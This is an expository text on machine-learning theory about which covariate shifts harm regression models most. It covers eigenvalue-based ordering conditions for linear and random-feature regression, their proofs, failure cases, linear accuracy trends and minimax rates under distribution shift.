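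The learner estimates a coefficient by observing how labels change as inputs vary along a direction. If the training inputs vary little in that direction (a small λᵢ), the noise hides the change and the estimate is poor. A poor estimate harms deployment performance only to the extent that deployment inputs vary in the same direction, which rᵢ measures. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) interprets a more general version of this formula in the same way, with one factor for how precisely the training data determine the parameters and another for how much deployment performance depends on that precision.

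The other factors are the same for every shift, so they affect the amount of harm but not the order. With 60 features and 181 examples, n/(m − n − 1) is 0.5. With 1,261 examples it is 0.05, so every shift does a tenth as much harm. Harm tends to zero as the training set grows, and is exactly zero if the labels contain no noise. Both results assume that the true relation is linear. If it is curved, least squares fits the best line for the training inputs, which may be a poor line for the deployment inputs however many examples there are.

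Importance weighting could help if the relation were curved, but here the linear model is correct, so there is no misspecification to correct. Ge and colleagues note that in this case the weighted method has an error bound at least as high as the unweighted one. Whether the learner knows about the shift therefore matters less here than it did in the choice between models f and g.

The formula also assumes that the mean of the inputs stays at zero. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give a large-sample version that allows the mean to move and does not need Gaussian training inputs. It contains the same sum of rᵢ/λᵢ, except that each rᵢ is increased by the squared distance the mean moves along that eigendirection. Moving the mean by one unit along an eigendirection adds 0.5 to the sum if the training variance in that direction is 2, but adds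 2 if the variance is 0.5. The added term is never negative, so a change in the mean alone cannot reduce the error, whereas a change in the covariance matrix can.

### A family of shifts with two variances

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simple family of shifts that has two parameters, α for the training data and θ for the shift. With α = 2, a third of the eigendirections (the strong directions) have a training variance of 2, and the other two thirds (the weak directions) have a variance of 1/2, so the average variance is 1. Many real datasets have a more extreme version of this pattern, with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones.

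In deployment, the variances are proportional to 2^θ in the strong directions and 2^(−θ) in the weak ones, scaled to keep their average at 1. There is no shift when θ = 1. At θ = 0, every variance is 1, and the average of r/λ is ⅓ × 1/2 + ⅔ × 1/(1/2) = 1.5. The error and harm in the table are for 60 features, 181 examples and a noise variance of 1.

| θ | r in strong directions | r in weak directions | Average of r/λ | Error | Harm |
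|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The shift at θ = 2 helps because the deployment inputs vary mostly in directions that the learner has estimated well. Increasing θ further would help more, but the average of r/λ can't fall below 0.5 while the average variance stays at 1. The average is 0.5 when the inputs vary only in the strong directions and 2 when they vary only in the weak ones, so a shift of this kind can at most halve or double the error.

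KL divergence ranks two of these shifts in the wrong order. For the zero-mean Gaussian inputs used here, it is the sum over eigendirections of ½(r/λ − 1 − log(r/λ)). With 60 features, this is about 8.1 nats at θ = 0 and 9.1 nats at θ = 2, so the helpful shift (θ = 2) is further from the training distribution than the harmful one (θ = 0). The −log(r/λ) term grows without limit as r/λ falls towards zero, so losing variance in the weak directions adds a lot to the KL divergence, even though it can only reduce the error of least squares.

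### Why one number is not enough

The sum of rᵢ/λᵢ equals the trace of Σ*Σ⁻¹ (the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries). The trace is the only part of the formula that differs between shifts, so it alone determines how any two shifts rank for least squares.

The order holds on average over training sets, so a particular trained model may not follow it. By chance, the model's coefficients might be accurate in the weak directions and inaccurate in the strong ones, in which case the shift at θ = 2 would harm its performance.

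A different learner can also rank the shifts differently, because the weight 1/λ on each overlap coefficient is specific to least squares. Ridge regression, for example, minimizes the average squared training error plus a constant k times the sum of the squared coefficients. With enough data to make noise negligible, it shrinks the coefficient in direction i to λᵢ/(λᵢ + k) of its true value. If the true coefficients are equally large in every direction, the error is proportional to Σᵢ rᵢ × (k/(λᵢ + k))². The weight on rᵢ still falls as λᵢ rises, but less steeply than 1/λᵢ when λᵢ is small.

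We need at least three different variances to see the effect. In this example, the strong, middle and weak directions have training variances of 3, 1 and 0.25. Shift A swaps the variances of the middle and weak directions, and shift B swaps those of the strong and middle directions.

| | Strong direction | Middle direction | Weak direction | Weighted sum, least squares | Weighted sum, ridge (k = 1) |
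|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Shift A | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 | 0.89 |
| Shift B | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 4.33 | 0.97 |

Both shifts raise the error of both methods, but A is worse for least squares and B is worse for ridge regression. The trace of Σ*Σ⁻¹ ranks A above B and does not show that the order depends on the learner. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore look for a condition that involves every eigendirection, which they also use for random-feature regression.

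### The ordering condition and its proof

Take any two shifts, with overlap coefficients r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ relative to the same training distribution. Shift 1 is easier than shift 2, and shift 2 is harder than shift 1, if

- the total variance under shift 1 is no larger than under shift 2, and
- the ratio r₁ᵢ/r₂ᵢ never falls as λᵢ rises.

The second part means that shift 1 puts relatively more of its variance than shift 2 does in directions where the training data had more variance. In the two-variance family, when the first of two θ values is larger, the ratio is higher in the strong directions, so a larger θ always gives an easier shift. If several eigendirections have the same training variance, we can choose them in many ways. The choice affects their individual overlap coefficients but not the average within the group, so the condition uses that average.

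The error of least squares is no larger after the easier shift than after the harder one. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter version of the same work by Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, states this correctly. The longer paper's main text has a misprint that puts the error after shift 1 on both sides of the inequality.

For the proof, number the eigendirections from the smallest λ to the largest. Let T₁ and T₂ be the total variances under the two shifts, and define

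- qᵢ = r₂ᵢ/T₂, the share of shift 2's variance in direction i,
- aᵢ = r₁ᵢ/r₂ᵢ, which never falls as i rises, and
- cᵢ = 1/λᵢ, which never rises as i rises.

The shares qᵢ are positive and sum to one. Since r₁ᵢ = T₂qᵢaᵢ, the quantity that determines the error after shift 1 is

Σ r₁ᵢ/λᵢ = T₂ Σ qᵢaᵢcᵢ

The next step is the Harris inequality, which for finite lists like these is also known as Chebyshev's sum inequality. It limits the average of a product when one factor rises and the other falls:

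Σ qᵢaᵢcᵢ ≤ (Σ qᵢaᵢ)(Σ qᵢcᵢ)

The double sum ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)(cᵢ − cⱼ) expands to the left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side. For every pair of directions, aᵢ − aⱼ and cᵢ − cⱼ have opposite signs or at least one is zero, so no term is positive and the inequality holds.

Both averages on the right are easy to calculate. The first is Σ qᵢaᵢ = T₁/T₂, and the second is Σ qᵢcᵢ = (1/T₂) Σ r₂ᵢ/λᵢ. Substituting them gives

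Σ r₁ᵢ/λᵢ ≤ (T₁/T₂) Σ r₂ᵢ/λᵢ ≤ Σ r₂ᵢ/λᵢ

where the last step holds because T₁ is no larger than T₂. Multiplying by σ²/(m − n − 1) turns the two sums into the two errors, which completes the proof.

### What the condition adds, and what it leaves unranked

The proof requires only that the weights cᵢ are positive and never increase with λ. It therefore also works for the ridge weights above, and for any learner whose error is a sum of overlap coefficients with such weights. If the condition ranks two shifts, the order is the same for all of these learners. The condition doesn't rank A and B, because the ratio of A's overlap coefficients to B's is 4 in the weak direction, 0.08 in the middle one and 3 in the strong one.

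Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is quite strict and leaves many shifts incomparable. These learners can agree on which of two shifts is harder even when the condition does not rank them. For example, shift A moves 0.75 of the variance from the middle direction to the weak one, which can't reduce the error if the weak direction has at least as high a weight as the middle one. But the condition does not rank A against no shift, because the ratio r/λ falls from 4 to 0.25 and then rises to 1 as λ increases.

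A weaker test compares, for each k, the total variance the two shifts put in the k directions with the least training variance. If shift 1 never puts more there than shift 2, its error is no larger for any non-negative weights that never rise with λ. We can prove this by building such weights from layers, each covering only the directions below some value of λ, as with the spreads of losses in the previous section. The converse also holds, because a single layer is itself a possible set of weights. This test ranks A as harder than no shift. It still doesn't rank A against B, because A puts more variance in the direction with the least training variance (1 against 0.25) but less in the lowest two combined (1.25 against 3.25).

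Unlike the weaker test, the stricter condition still holds if we consider only some of the directions or multiply each direction's contribution by an arbitrary positive factor. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a lemma that, after multiplying by any such factors, applying a further weight that never rises with λ cannot increase the ratio of the easier shift's sum to the harder shift's. This lemma is useful for nonlinear models, whose error formulas contain several weights.

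The results above require more examples than features. With fewer examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on this method's error for data in which a few directions have high variance and very many have low variance. It assumes that the training and deployment covariance matrices have the same eigendirections, so r is simply the deployment eigenvalue. In the high-variance directions, label noise contributes error in proportion to r/λ, as in ordinary least squares. In the low-variance directions, its contribution is proportional to r × λ, so the weight on r rises with λ and the ordering condition does not control this part of the error.

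Mallinar and colleagues also tested the method on real images. Blurring the deployment images improved performance, and adding noise worsened it. Both results fit the idea that error rises when deployment data vary more in directions where the training data vary little. Blurring reduces variance in such directions because it removes fine detail, which accounts for little of the variance in ordinary photographs. Pixel noise adds variance in every direction, including these. The results match the theory only qualitatively, since neither change is certain to be a pure covariate shift. The correct label depends on the original image, and a blurred or noisy version may contain less information about that label.

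## Does the same ordering hold for nonlinear models, and where does it fail?

The condition that ranks shifts for linear regression also ranks them for random-feature regression, a simple kind of neural network, if the labels are not too noisy and the shifts do not change the overall scale of the inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove this for very large networks and datasets. When the labels are noisier or the scale changes, an easier shift can do more harm than a harder one.

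### Random-feature regression

A random-feature network has one hidden layer of N units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the n input features and passes it through an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These weights are random and stay fixed. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and training fits only the weights in this last sum, so the method is ridge regression on N random nonlinear features.

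Tripuraneni and colleagues again assume Gaussian inputs with mean zero and labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise with variance σ². They also assume the true coefficients are random and, on average, equally large in every direction. They derive the exact error in the limit where the number of training examples m, the number of input features n and the width N all grow without bound in fixed proportion. A network is overparameterized when N/m is above 1. Simulations with 512 input features agreed well with the formulas.

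In this limit, the network can only learn linear functions of its inputs. Each hidden unit behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, so the activation function matters only through a few constants. The most important here is ω, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the linear part, multiplied by the average variance of the inputs. For inputs with an average variance of 1, ω is 0.36 for ReLU and zero for a linear activation.

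### Why harder shifts raise the error

The definition of an easier shift extends the one from linear regression to infinitely many directions. The ratio E₁[r|λ]/E₂[r|λ] must now never fall as λ rises, where E₁[r|λ] and E₂[r|λ] are the average overlap coefficients under the two shifts among directions with training variance λ. Overall averages replace the total variances.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that if both shifts leave the average variance of the inputs at its training value, the harder shift has at least as high a bias as the easier one. If σ² is also at most ω, its total error is at least as high too. Bias here is the squared error of the average prediction, where the average is over random hidden weights and training sets. The rest of the error is variance, which comes from differences between individual trained networks.

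We can see why the bias follows the order by rewriting their formula for it as

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ × (k/(λᵢ + k))²

The number k depends on the width, the amount of data, the activation function and the regularization, but not on the shift. The weights are the same as for ridge regression, which learns a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + k) of each true coefficient, so the proof for linear regression also works here.

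The variance includes a term with weights proportional to λᵢ/(λᵢ + k)², which rise until λᵢ reaches k and then fall. In directions with very little training variance, the network hardly fits the coefficient, so label noise has little effect there. An easier shift can therefore raise the variance, and when it does, the ordering holds for total error only if the bias falls by at least as much.

### Noisy labels and the choice of regularization

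The effect of noise is easiest to see in an infinitely wide network. This is equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs with a constant g, which is ω plus an amount proportional to the regularization that the learner adds. The value of k solves k = (n/m)(g + the average of λᵢk/(λᵢ + k)). Writing B for the bias without a shift, we can rearrange the error given by Tripuraneni and colleagues as

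error = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ × k(k + cλᵢ)/(λᵢ + k)², where c = (σ² + B)/(g + B)

Differentiating the weight on rᵢ shows that the weight never increases with λᵢ if c ≤ 2. If σ² ≤ ω, then σ² ≤ g as well, so c ≤ 1 and the order holds. The condition σ² ≤ ω is therefore stricter than necessary for an infinitely wide network, but very noisy labels do break the order.

Tripuraneni and colleagues demonstrate this with a ReLU network and four input features per training example. They use two shifts from their two-variance family, this time with training variances of 4 and 1/4. The easier shift has θ = 2 and the harder one has θ = −2. The table gives the errors computed from the infinite-width formula.

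| Noise variance | Added regularization | Error, easier shift | Error, harder shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 4 | None | 1.73 | 1.23 |
| 4 | Optimal | 0.83 | 0.99 |

With a noise variance of 4, c is about 6 and the easier shift produces the larger error. The order fails here for a network that has fitted so much noise that it does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 1 after either shift.

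Optimal regularization restores the order. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the best choice for an infinitely wide network is g = σ² for every shift that keeps the scale the same. Then c is 1 and the weight on rᵢ simplifies to k/(λᵢ + k), which always falls as λᵢ rises. The learner can find this g without knowing the shift, although the added regularization must be negative if σ² is below ω. No such proof exists for networks of finite width. In a numerical example with 16 hidden units per training example, optimal regularization again made the total error fall as shifts became easier, including when the noise variance was 4.

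At finite width, the data used to tune the regularization also matters. If N/m is below 1 and the shift is hard, the best regularization value for the deployment distribution can be much larger than the best for the training distribution. The two values are similar for overparameterized networks.

### Changes in the scale of the inputs

In linear regression, doubling the variance of every deployment input doubles the error. A nonlinear activation function can respond differently to larger or smaller inputs, so changing their scale also changes how well the trained output weights fit the hidden units.

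Let ξ be the slope of an activation function's linear part on deployment inputs divided by its slope on training inputs. The network then behaves as if its average coefficient in direction i were ξλᵢ/(λᵢ + k) times the true one, and the weight on rᵢ in the bias becomes

(1 − ξλᵢ/(λᵢ + k))²

If ξ is at most 1, this weight still falls as λᵢ rises. If ξ is larger than 1, the weight reaches zero at λᵢ = k/(ξ − 1) and then rises, because the network overestimates the coefficients in directions whose training variance exceeds this value. Moving deployment inputs towards those directions makes the shift easier under the definition but can increase the error.

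Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with the activation function x·exp(−x²), which is steepest near zero. If the average variance of the inputs falls from 1 in training to 0.25 in deployment, ξ is 2.83. In the strongest directions, the estimated coefficient can then approach 2.83 times the true one, which gives a weight of 3.3, whereas ignoring the direction completely would give a weight of 1. In their calculations, both bias and total error rose over part of the range as shifts became easier, even with optimal regularization.

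ReLU avoids the problem because doubling its input doubles its output. Its linear part therefore has the same slope at every scale, so ξ is always 1. ReLU also meets the other conditions on scale in the general version of the theorem. For other activation functions, standardizing the inputs helps. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that this is common practice and that normalization layers have a similar effect.

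### Two shifts that swap places

If the order does not rank two shifts, which one is worse can depend on the network. Tripuraneni and colleagues show this with four kinds of direction, each making up a quarter of all directions, with training variances of 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Each shift rearranges these variances, except μ₄, which leaves them unchanged. The last two rows give the bias for two values of k.

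| | μ₁ | μ₂ | μ₃ | μ₄ (no shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r where λ = 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| r where λ = 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| r where λ = 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| r where λ = 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Bias, k = 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Bias, k = 1 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 0.131 |

The ratios of μ₂'s overlap coefficients to μ₃'s are 1/6, 3, 5 and 2/5, from the largest training variance to the smallest. The order can rank the two shifts only if these ratios steadily rise or steadily fall. Only the last ratio breaks the pattern, but that is enough to make the worse shift depend on k. At k = 0.1, the network has learned every direction fairly well except the weakest, which contains most of μ₃'s variance, so μ₃ is worse. At k = 1, the network has also learned little in the next weakest direction, which contains most of μ₂'s variance,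 and μ₂ is slightly worse.

Both values of k are realistic. For a ReLU network with no added regularization and twice as many training examples as input features, k is 1 when there are about 0.13 hidden units per example and 0.1 when there are about 0.75. Tripuraneni and colleagues plot the total error and find that the curves for μ₂ and μ₃ cross as the network gets wider. The curves also cross when the width stays fixed and the activation function changes, from ReLU towards functions that give more negative outputs for negative inputs. (They state that the scale of these shifts is 1, but that is the sum of the four variances, and their average is 0.25. All four shifts have the same average, so the comparison still works.)

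The order ranks only two of the six pairs, placing μ₁ and μ₂ as more harmful than no shift. Some pairs can be guaranteed a ranking without meeting the condition on the ratios, although Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude from the crossing curves that the condition is necessary. If σ² is at most ω and the scale is equal, the total error at any width is a constant plus a weighted sum of the overlap coefficients, with positive weights that never rise with λ. The weaker test from linear regression, which compares the total variance in the weakest directions, therefore applies here too. It ranks every pair except μ₂ and μ₃, with μ₁ the most harmful and no shift the least.

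### Bounds for shifts that the order does not rank

Tripuraneni and colleagues also bound the error after a shift that the order cannot compare with no shift. Consider the ratio E[r|λ]/λ, which tells how much the shift multiplies the variance in directions with training variance λ. Let U(λ) be the largest value of this ratio among training variances up to λ, and L(λ) the smallest. U never falls as λ rises and L never rises, so the two functions form an envelope around the ratio. If the scale is equal and σ² is at most ω, then

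(average of λL(λ) / average of λ) × E₀ ≤ error ≤ (average of λU(λ) / average of λ) × E₀

where E₀ is the error without a shift and the averages are over all training eigendirections. The same bounds hold for bias at any level of noise.

To bound the bias from above, we replace each overlap coefficient with λᵢU(λᵢ), which is at least as large. The weights on the coefficients decrease as λ increases, while U increases, so by the Harris inequality the new sum is at most the bias without a shift times the λ-weighted average of U. The lower bound uses L the same way, but L decreases along with the weights, so the inequality reverses.

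These bounds are useful when the ratio deviates only a little from a steady rise or fall. In an example from the paper, λ is spread evenly between 0 and 2π and the overlap coefficient is λ − c sin³(λ), where c here sets the size of the deviation. The lower factor is about 1 − 0.68c and the upper about 1 + 0.13c, so for c = 0.3 the error is between 0.80 and 1.04 times its unshifted value.

The bounds for μ₃ are very loose. The ratio is 15 in the weakest direction, so U equals 15 everywhere and the upper bound is 15 times the unshifted error. L falls from 15 to 1 and then to 1/6, which gives a lower bound of 0.86 times the unshifted error. These bounds do not show whether μ₃ is harmful, although the weaker test does. The actual bias is 4.3 times its unshifted value at k = 0.1 and 1.5 times at k = 1.

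### Wider networks and linear trends

A harder shift does less additional harm to a wider network. For overparameterized networks with no added regularization and inputs of equal scale, k stops changing with width, and the error after a shift has the form

error = A + C/(N/m − 1) × (ω + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢk/(λᵢ + k))

A depends on the shift but not on the width, and C depends on neither. The bracket is at least as large for a harder shift, because the weights k/(λᵢ + k) decrease as λᵢ increases. The difference in error between a harder and an easier shift therefore shrinks as N grows, but it need not reach zero.

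The width affects the error only through 1/(N/m − 1), so as the width varies, the error on shifted data is an exact linear function of the error on unshifted data, even for shifts that the order does not rank. The slope is the shifted bracket divided by the unshifted one. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that it is at least 1 for a shift harder than no shift and at most 1 for an easier one. In the example with four variances, an overparameterized ReLU network with twice as many training examples as input features has slopes of 1.57 for μ₁, 1.40 for μ₂ and 1.50 for μ₃.

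Researchers had already observed such lines for image classifiers. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite 2019 work by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and a newly collected test set for the same task. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original test set tended to go with 1.7 more points on the new one. Tripuraneni and colleagues also plot existing results for many classifiers on the larger ImageNet dataset. The slope is above 1 for greyscale versions of the images, which are harder, and below 1 for images whose labels human annotators agreed on most, which are easier.

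These results match the theory in direction only. The classifiers differ in architecture as well as size, and the theory concerns squared error for networks with random features. The theoretical line also bends sharply when the networks are underparameterized, but a small amount of regularization causes only slight deviations.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain these trends without assuming Gaussian inputs or covariate shift. If better models correctly classify almost everything that worse models do, the difference in accuracy between two models is approximately the probability of the examples that only the better one classifies correctly. If a shift multiplies the probability of every such group of examples by roughly the same factor, it scales all differences in accuracy by about that factor, so the models' accuracies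 before and after the shift fall close to a line.

For 66 ImageNet models, they found that the worse model of a pair was right where the better one was wrong on less than 9% of images. On a newly collected test set, the probabilities of the relevant groups changed by factors between 0.69 and 1.38, apart from small additive differences. They also show that their result depends on the models being similar. If three models make independent mistakes, a shift within the same limits could change their accuracies from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, making the middle model the worst. Their argument explains why a line appears but, unlike the work of Tripuraneni and colleagues, does not predict its slope from the variances of the inputs.

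Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging on the Frontier*, cite two later studies and argue that the trend fails in most of the more realistic scenarios. They propose a weaker rule, that if one model does at least as well as another on each of several benchmarks, it also does at least as well on a new task. Even this holds only approximately in the two suites of language-model and vision-language-model benchmarks they examined. The rule ranks models and does not determine which of two shifts is worse.

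### When the error measure changes the answer

*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) studies when lower risk in training guarantees lower risk in deployment. It considers linear models with ridge regularization in the same kind of large limit, and allows many training losses, noise levels and amounts of data. Its main result assumes that the training inputs have the same variance in every direction they occupy. There is then only one value of λ, so the order above can compare only total variances.

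How hard the shift is still depends on which directions have large true coefficients, a factor that Tripuraneni and colleagues average out. Let κ be the average deployment variance over the directions that occur in training, and let γ be the same average weighted by the squared true coefficients. If κ/γ is above 1, deployment inputs vary more in directions that matter less for the label.

In the limit, the fitted coefficients are a times the true ones plus random noise of size d. For Gaussian inputs, the error rate of a linear classifier depends only on the relative sizes of these two parts. The tangent of π times the error rate is d/a in training, and √κ d/(√γ a) in deployment if no new directions appear there. Hence

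tan(π × deployment error rate) = √(κ/γ) × tan(π × training error rate)

If κ/γ is 5, an error rate of 0.10 rises to 0.20 and one of 0.05 rises to 0.11. If κ/γ is 1/5, an error rate of 0.10 falls to about 0.05. So for these classifiers, κ/γ gives a total order of the shifts that introduce no new directions, and this order is the same for every model in the class.

Squared error behaves differently. Up to a common factor, errors in the fitted coefficients contribute (1 − a)² + d² in training and γ(1 − a)² + κd² in deployment. If γ = 1 and κ = 5, a model with a training error of 0.1 still has an error of 0.1 after the shift if the error comes entirely from shrinking the coefficients, but 0.5 if it comes entirely from noise. The training error determines the deployment error only if κ = γ, in which case the relation is linear.

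In simulations, LeJeune and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the two distributions for the logistic and hinge losses, which are commonly used to train classifiers. They recommend choosing among classifiers by error rate instead. Replacing ridge regularization with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients also breaks the relation for classification unless κ equals γ.

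They tested the formula on deep networks trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. As training progressed, they compared accuracy on MNIST with accuracy on ARDIS, a harder set of handwritten digits. With two parameters chosen for each network, the curves fitted six of the seven architectures well, all but ResNet50. The good fit is less impressive because both parameters were free to vary. Their best values also differed between architectures, so even here the severity of the shift depended on the network.

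### The same change can help or hurt

Mallinar and colleagues show that, for the minimum-norm method, the effect of a shift can depend strongly on the number of dimensions. They call a shift beneficial if it lowers excess risk and malignant if it raises it.

Suppose there are h strong directions, many weak ones and m training examples, and the shift multiplies the variance by α in the strong directions and by β in the weak ones. Relative to the noise variance, and up to constant factors, the error due to label noise changes

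from h/m + m/R to αh/m + βm/R

R is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. This error rises if the shift raises both variances, but if the shift raises one and lowers the other, the effect on the error depends on R.

One simulation by Mallinar and colleagues has 60 examples and 10 strong directions, with α = 2 and β = 0.1. With 100 weak directions, the expression falls from 0.77 to 0.39, so the shift is beneficial. With 1,000, it rises from 0.23 to 0.34, so the same change in variances is malignant. The crossover predicted by the formula is at about 324 weak directions, but this is approximate because the formula has unknown constants. They call the two regimes mild and severe overparameterization. In the severe regime, the noise is spread over so many weak directions that changes in those directions hardly matter.

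The order of Tripuraneni and colleagues does not rank this shift against no shift, because the shift moves variance towards strong directions but nearly doubles the total variance. The order can also fail when the total stays the same. Suppose there are 60 examples, 10 strong directions with a variance of 1 and 100,000 weak ones with a variance of 0.00001. If the strong variances fall to 0.95 and the weak ones rise to 0.000015, the total is still 11. The order ranks this shift as harder than no shift, but the expression above falls from 0.167 to 0.159.

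This is consistent with the theorem for random features. For linear models ω is zero, so any label noise violates the condition for total error, and only the bias is certain to follow the order. The two theories also agree on the variance. The weight λ/(λ + k)² is close to 1/λ when λ is much larger than k, and proportional to λ when λ is much smaller. Mallinar and colleagues find the first pattern in the strong directions and the second in the weak ones.

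They also added both blur and noise to photographs, which lowered the variance in strong directions and raised it in weak ones. As their theory predicts, this reduced accuracy in the mild regime and improved it in the severe regime.

### Trained deep networks

Nobody appears to have proved a comparable ordering of shifts for deep networks whose hidden layers are also trained. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave feature-learning models and other losses, such as the logistic loss, to future work. Even the literature on how well deep networks can estimate a function under covariate shift is small, according to *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026).

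*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies another class of nonlinear models, ensembles whose members each divide the input space at random. It proves that large enough ensembles can improve with more data at the best possible rate, and its results suggest that more severe shifts require larger ensembles. This resembles the benefit of width in random-feature networks.

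The closest evidence for trained networks comes from experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, who trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data until they fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, shifts that were beneficial or malignant in the linear theory had the same effects on the networks. When there were fewer dimensions than examples, both kinds of shift made performance worse, even with wider hidden layers. The supposedly beneficial shift still did less harm than the malignant one, so the theory ranked the two correctly but was wrong that one of them would help. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNets, a larger type of network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred and noisy images.

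## Which shifts demand the most training data?

The rankings so far apply to one model or one training method, so a shift may rank high only because that method works badly under it. We can remove this dependence by comparing how well the best possible learner could do after each shift, given the same number of training examples. A shift demands more data if this learner's error falls more slowly as the training set grows.

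### Minimax risk

Suppose a learner has m labelled training examples, and its error is its excess risk in deployment. A learner that ignores the data and always returns the same function has no error if that function happens to be right, so we can't find the best learner by looking at a single problem. The minimax risk compares learners by their worst result in a class of problems:

minimax risk = min over learners of (max over problems in the class of expected excess risk)

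Regression analyses often assume that the target function is Hölder, meaning that its values at two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs raised to a power s, where s is at most 1. When s = 1, the function's slope is bounded. If there is no shift and the inputs cover d dimensions evenly, the minimax squared error is proportional to m^(−2s/(2s+d)), where m is the number of training examples. For s = d = 1 the exponent is −2/3, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples. If a shift changes the exponent to −1/3, the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many.

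Some results give the worst-case rate over functions for a single shift. Others give the worst case over both functions and all shifts with the same value of some measure. Their rate is for the hardest of those shifts, and a particular shift among them may need much less data.

### The transfer exponent

To predict a smooth function at an input x, a learner relies mainly on training examples near x. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how scarce these are. Let B(x, h) be the ball of radius h around x, in units that give the input space a diameter of 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

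P(B(x, h)) ≥ C × h^γ × Q(B(x, h))

for every radius h up to 1 and essentially every deployment input x.

If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. If the training inputs fill a square evenly and the deployment inputs lie on a line through it, γ is 1, because a ball of small radius h around a point on the line has a probability proportional to h² in training and to h in deployment. If the training inputs lie on the line and the deployment inputs fill the square, γ is infinite, because most of the square contains no training inputs.

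No density ratio exists for the shift from the square to the line, and the total variation is 1. Kpotufe and Martinet note that the discrepancy for linear classifiers is at least 1/2 in such cases. Error bounds that add a distance this large are useless however large m is. The learner can still succeed, because training inputs surround every point of the line.

Their rates are for classification with two labels. They assume that the probability of a label is a Hölder function of the input, and use a number b to describe how rarely this probability is close to ½ in deployment. A larger b makes classification easier. If the deployment inputs cover d dimensions fairly evenly, the minimax excess error rate is proportional to

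m^(−(b+1)/(2 + (d+γ)/s))

A transfer exponent of γ therefore has the same effect as γ extra input dimensions. With s = b = d = 1, the rate's exponent is 2/3 when γ is 0, 1/2 when γ is 1 and 1/3 when γ is 3. A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches these rates, and no learner can improve on them for the whole class. This holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help.

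### Averaging over deployment inputs

The transfer exponent depends on the deployment inputs with the worst coverage, even if they are rare. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over deployment inputs instead:

ρ_h = E_Q[1 / P(B(X, h))]

This average determines the error of a simple method that predicts at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within a distance h. Smoothness limits the squared bias to about h^(2s). About m × P(B(x, h)) examples fall in the ball, so the variance is about 1 divided by this number. Averaged over deployment inputs, the error is therefore about

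h^(2s) + ρ_h/m

If ρ_h grows like h^(−a) as h shrinks, the best radius is about m^(−1/(2s+a)) and the error is about m^(−2s/(2s+a)). Without a shift, a equals the dimension d. Pathak and colleagues show that the growth of ρ_h characterizes the minimax rate for Hölder functions over a family of shifts. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) uses the same measure when each training input depends on the one before it.

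A transfer exponent of γ guarantees that a is at most d + γ, but a can be smaller. Pathak and colleagues therefore obtain faster rates for some shifts.

### Moments of the density ratio

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, measure shifts by the density ratio w. They study regression functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. If w never exceeds B, kernel ridge regression with well-chosen regularization reaches the minimax rate for many of these spaces, apart from logarithmic factors. With m training examples, the error is roughly what m/B examples would give without a shift.

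They also allow w to be unbounded if its second moment E_P[w²], which is the chi-squared divergence plus 1, is finite. They then cap the largest importance weights so that a few examples can't dominate the fit. This again gives the minimax rate apart from logarithmic factors.

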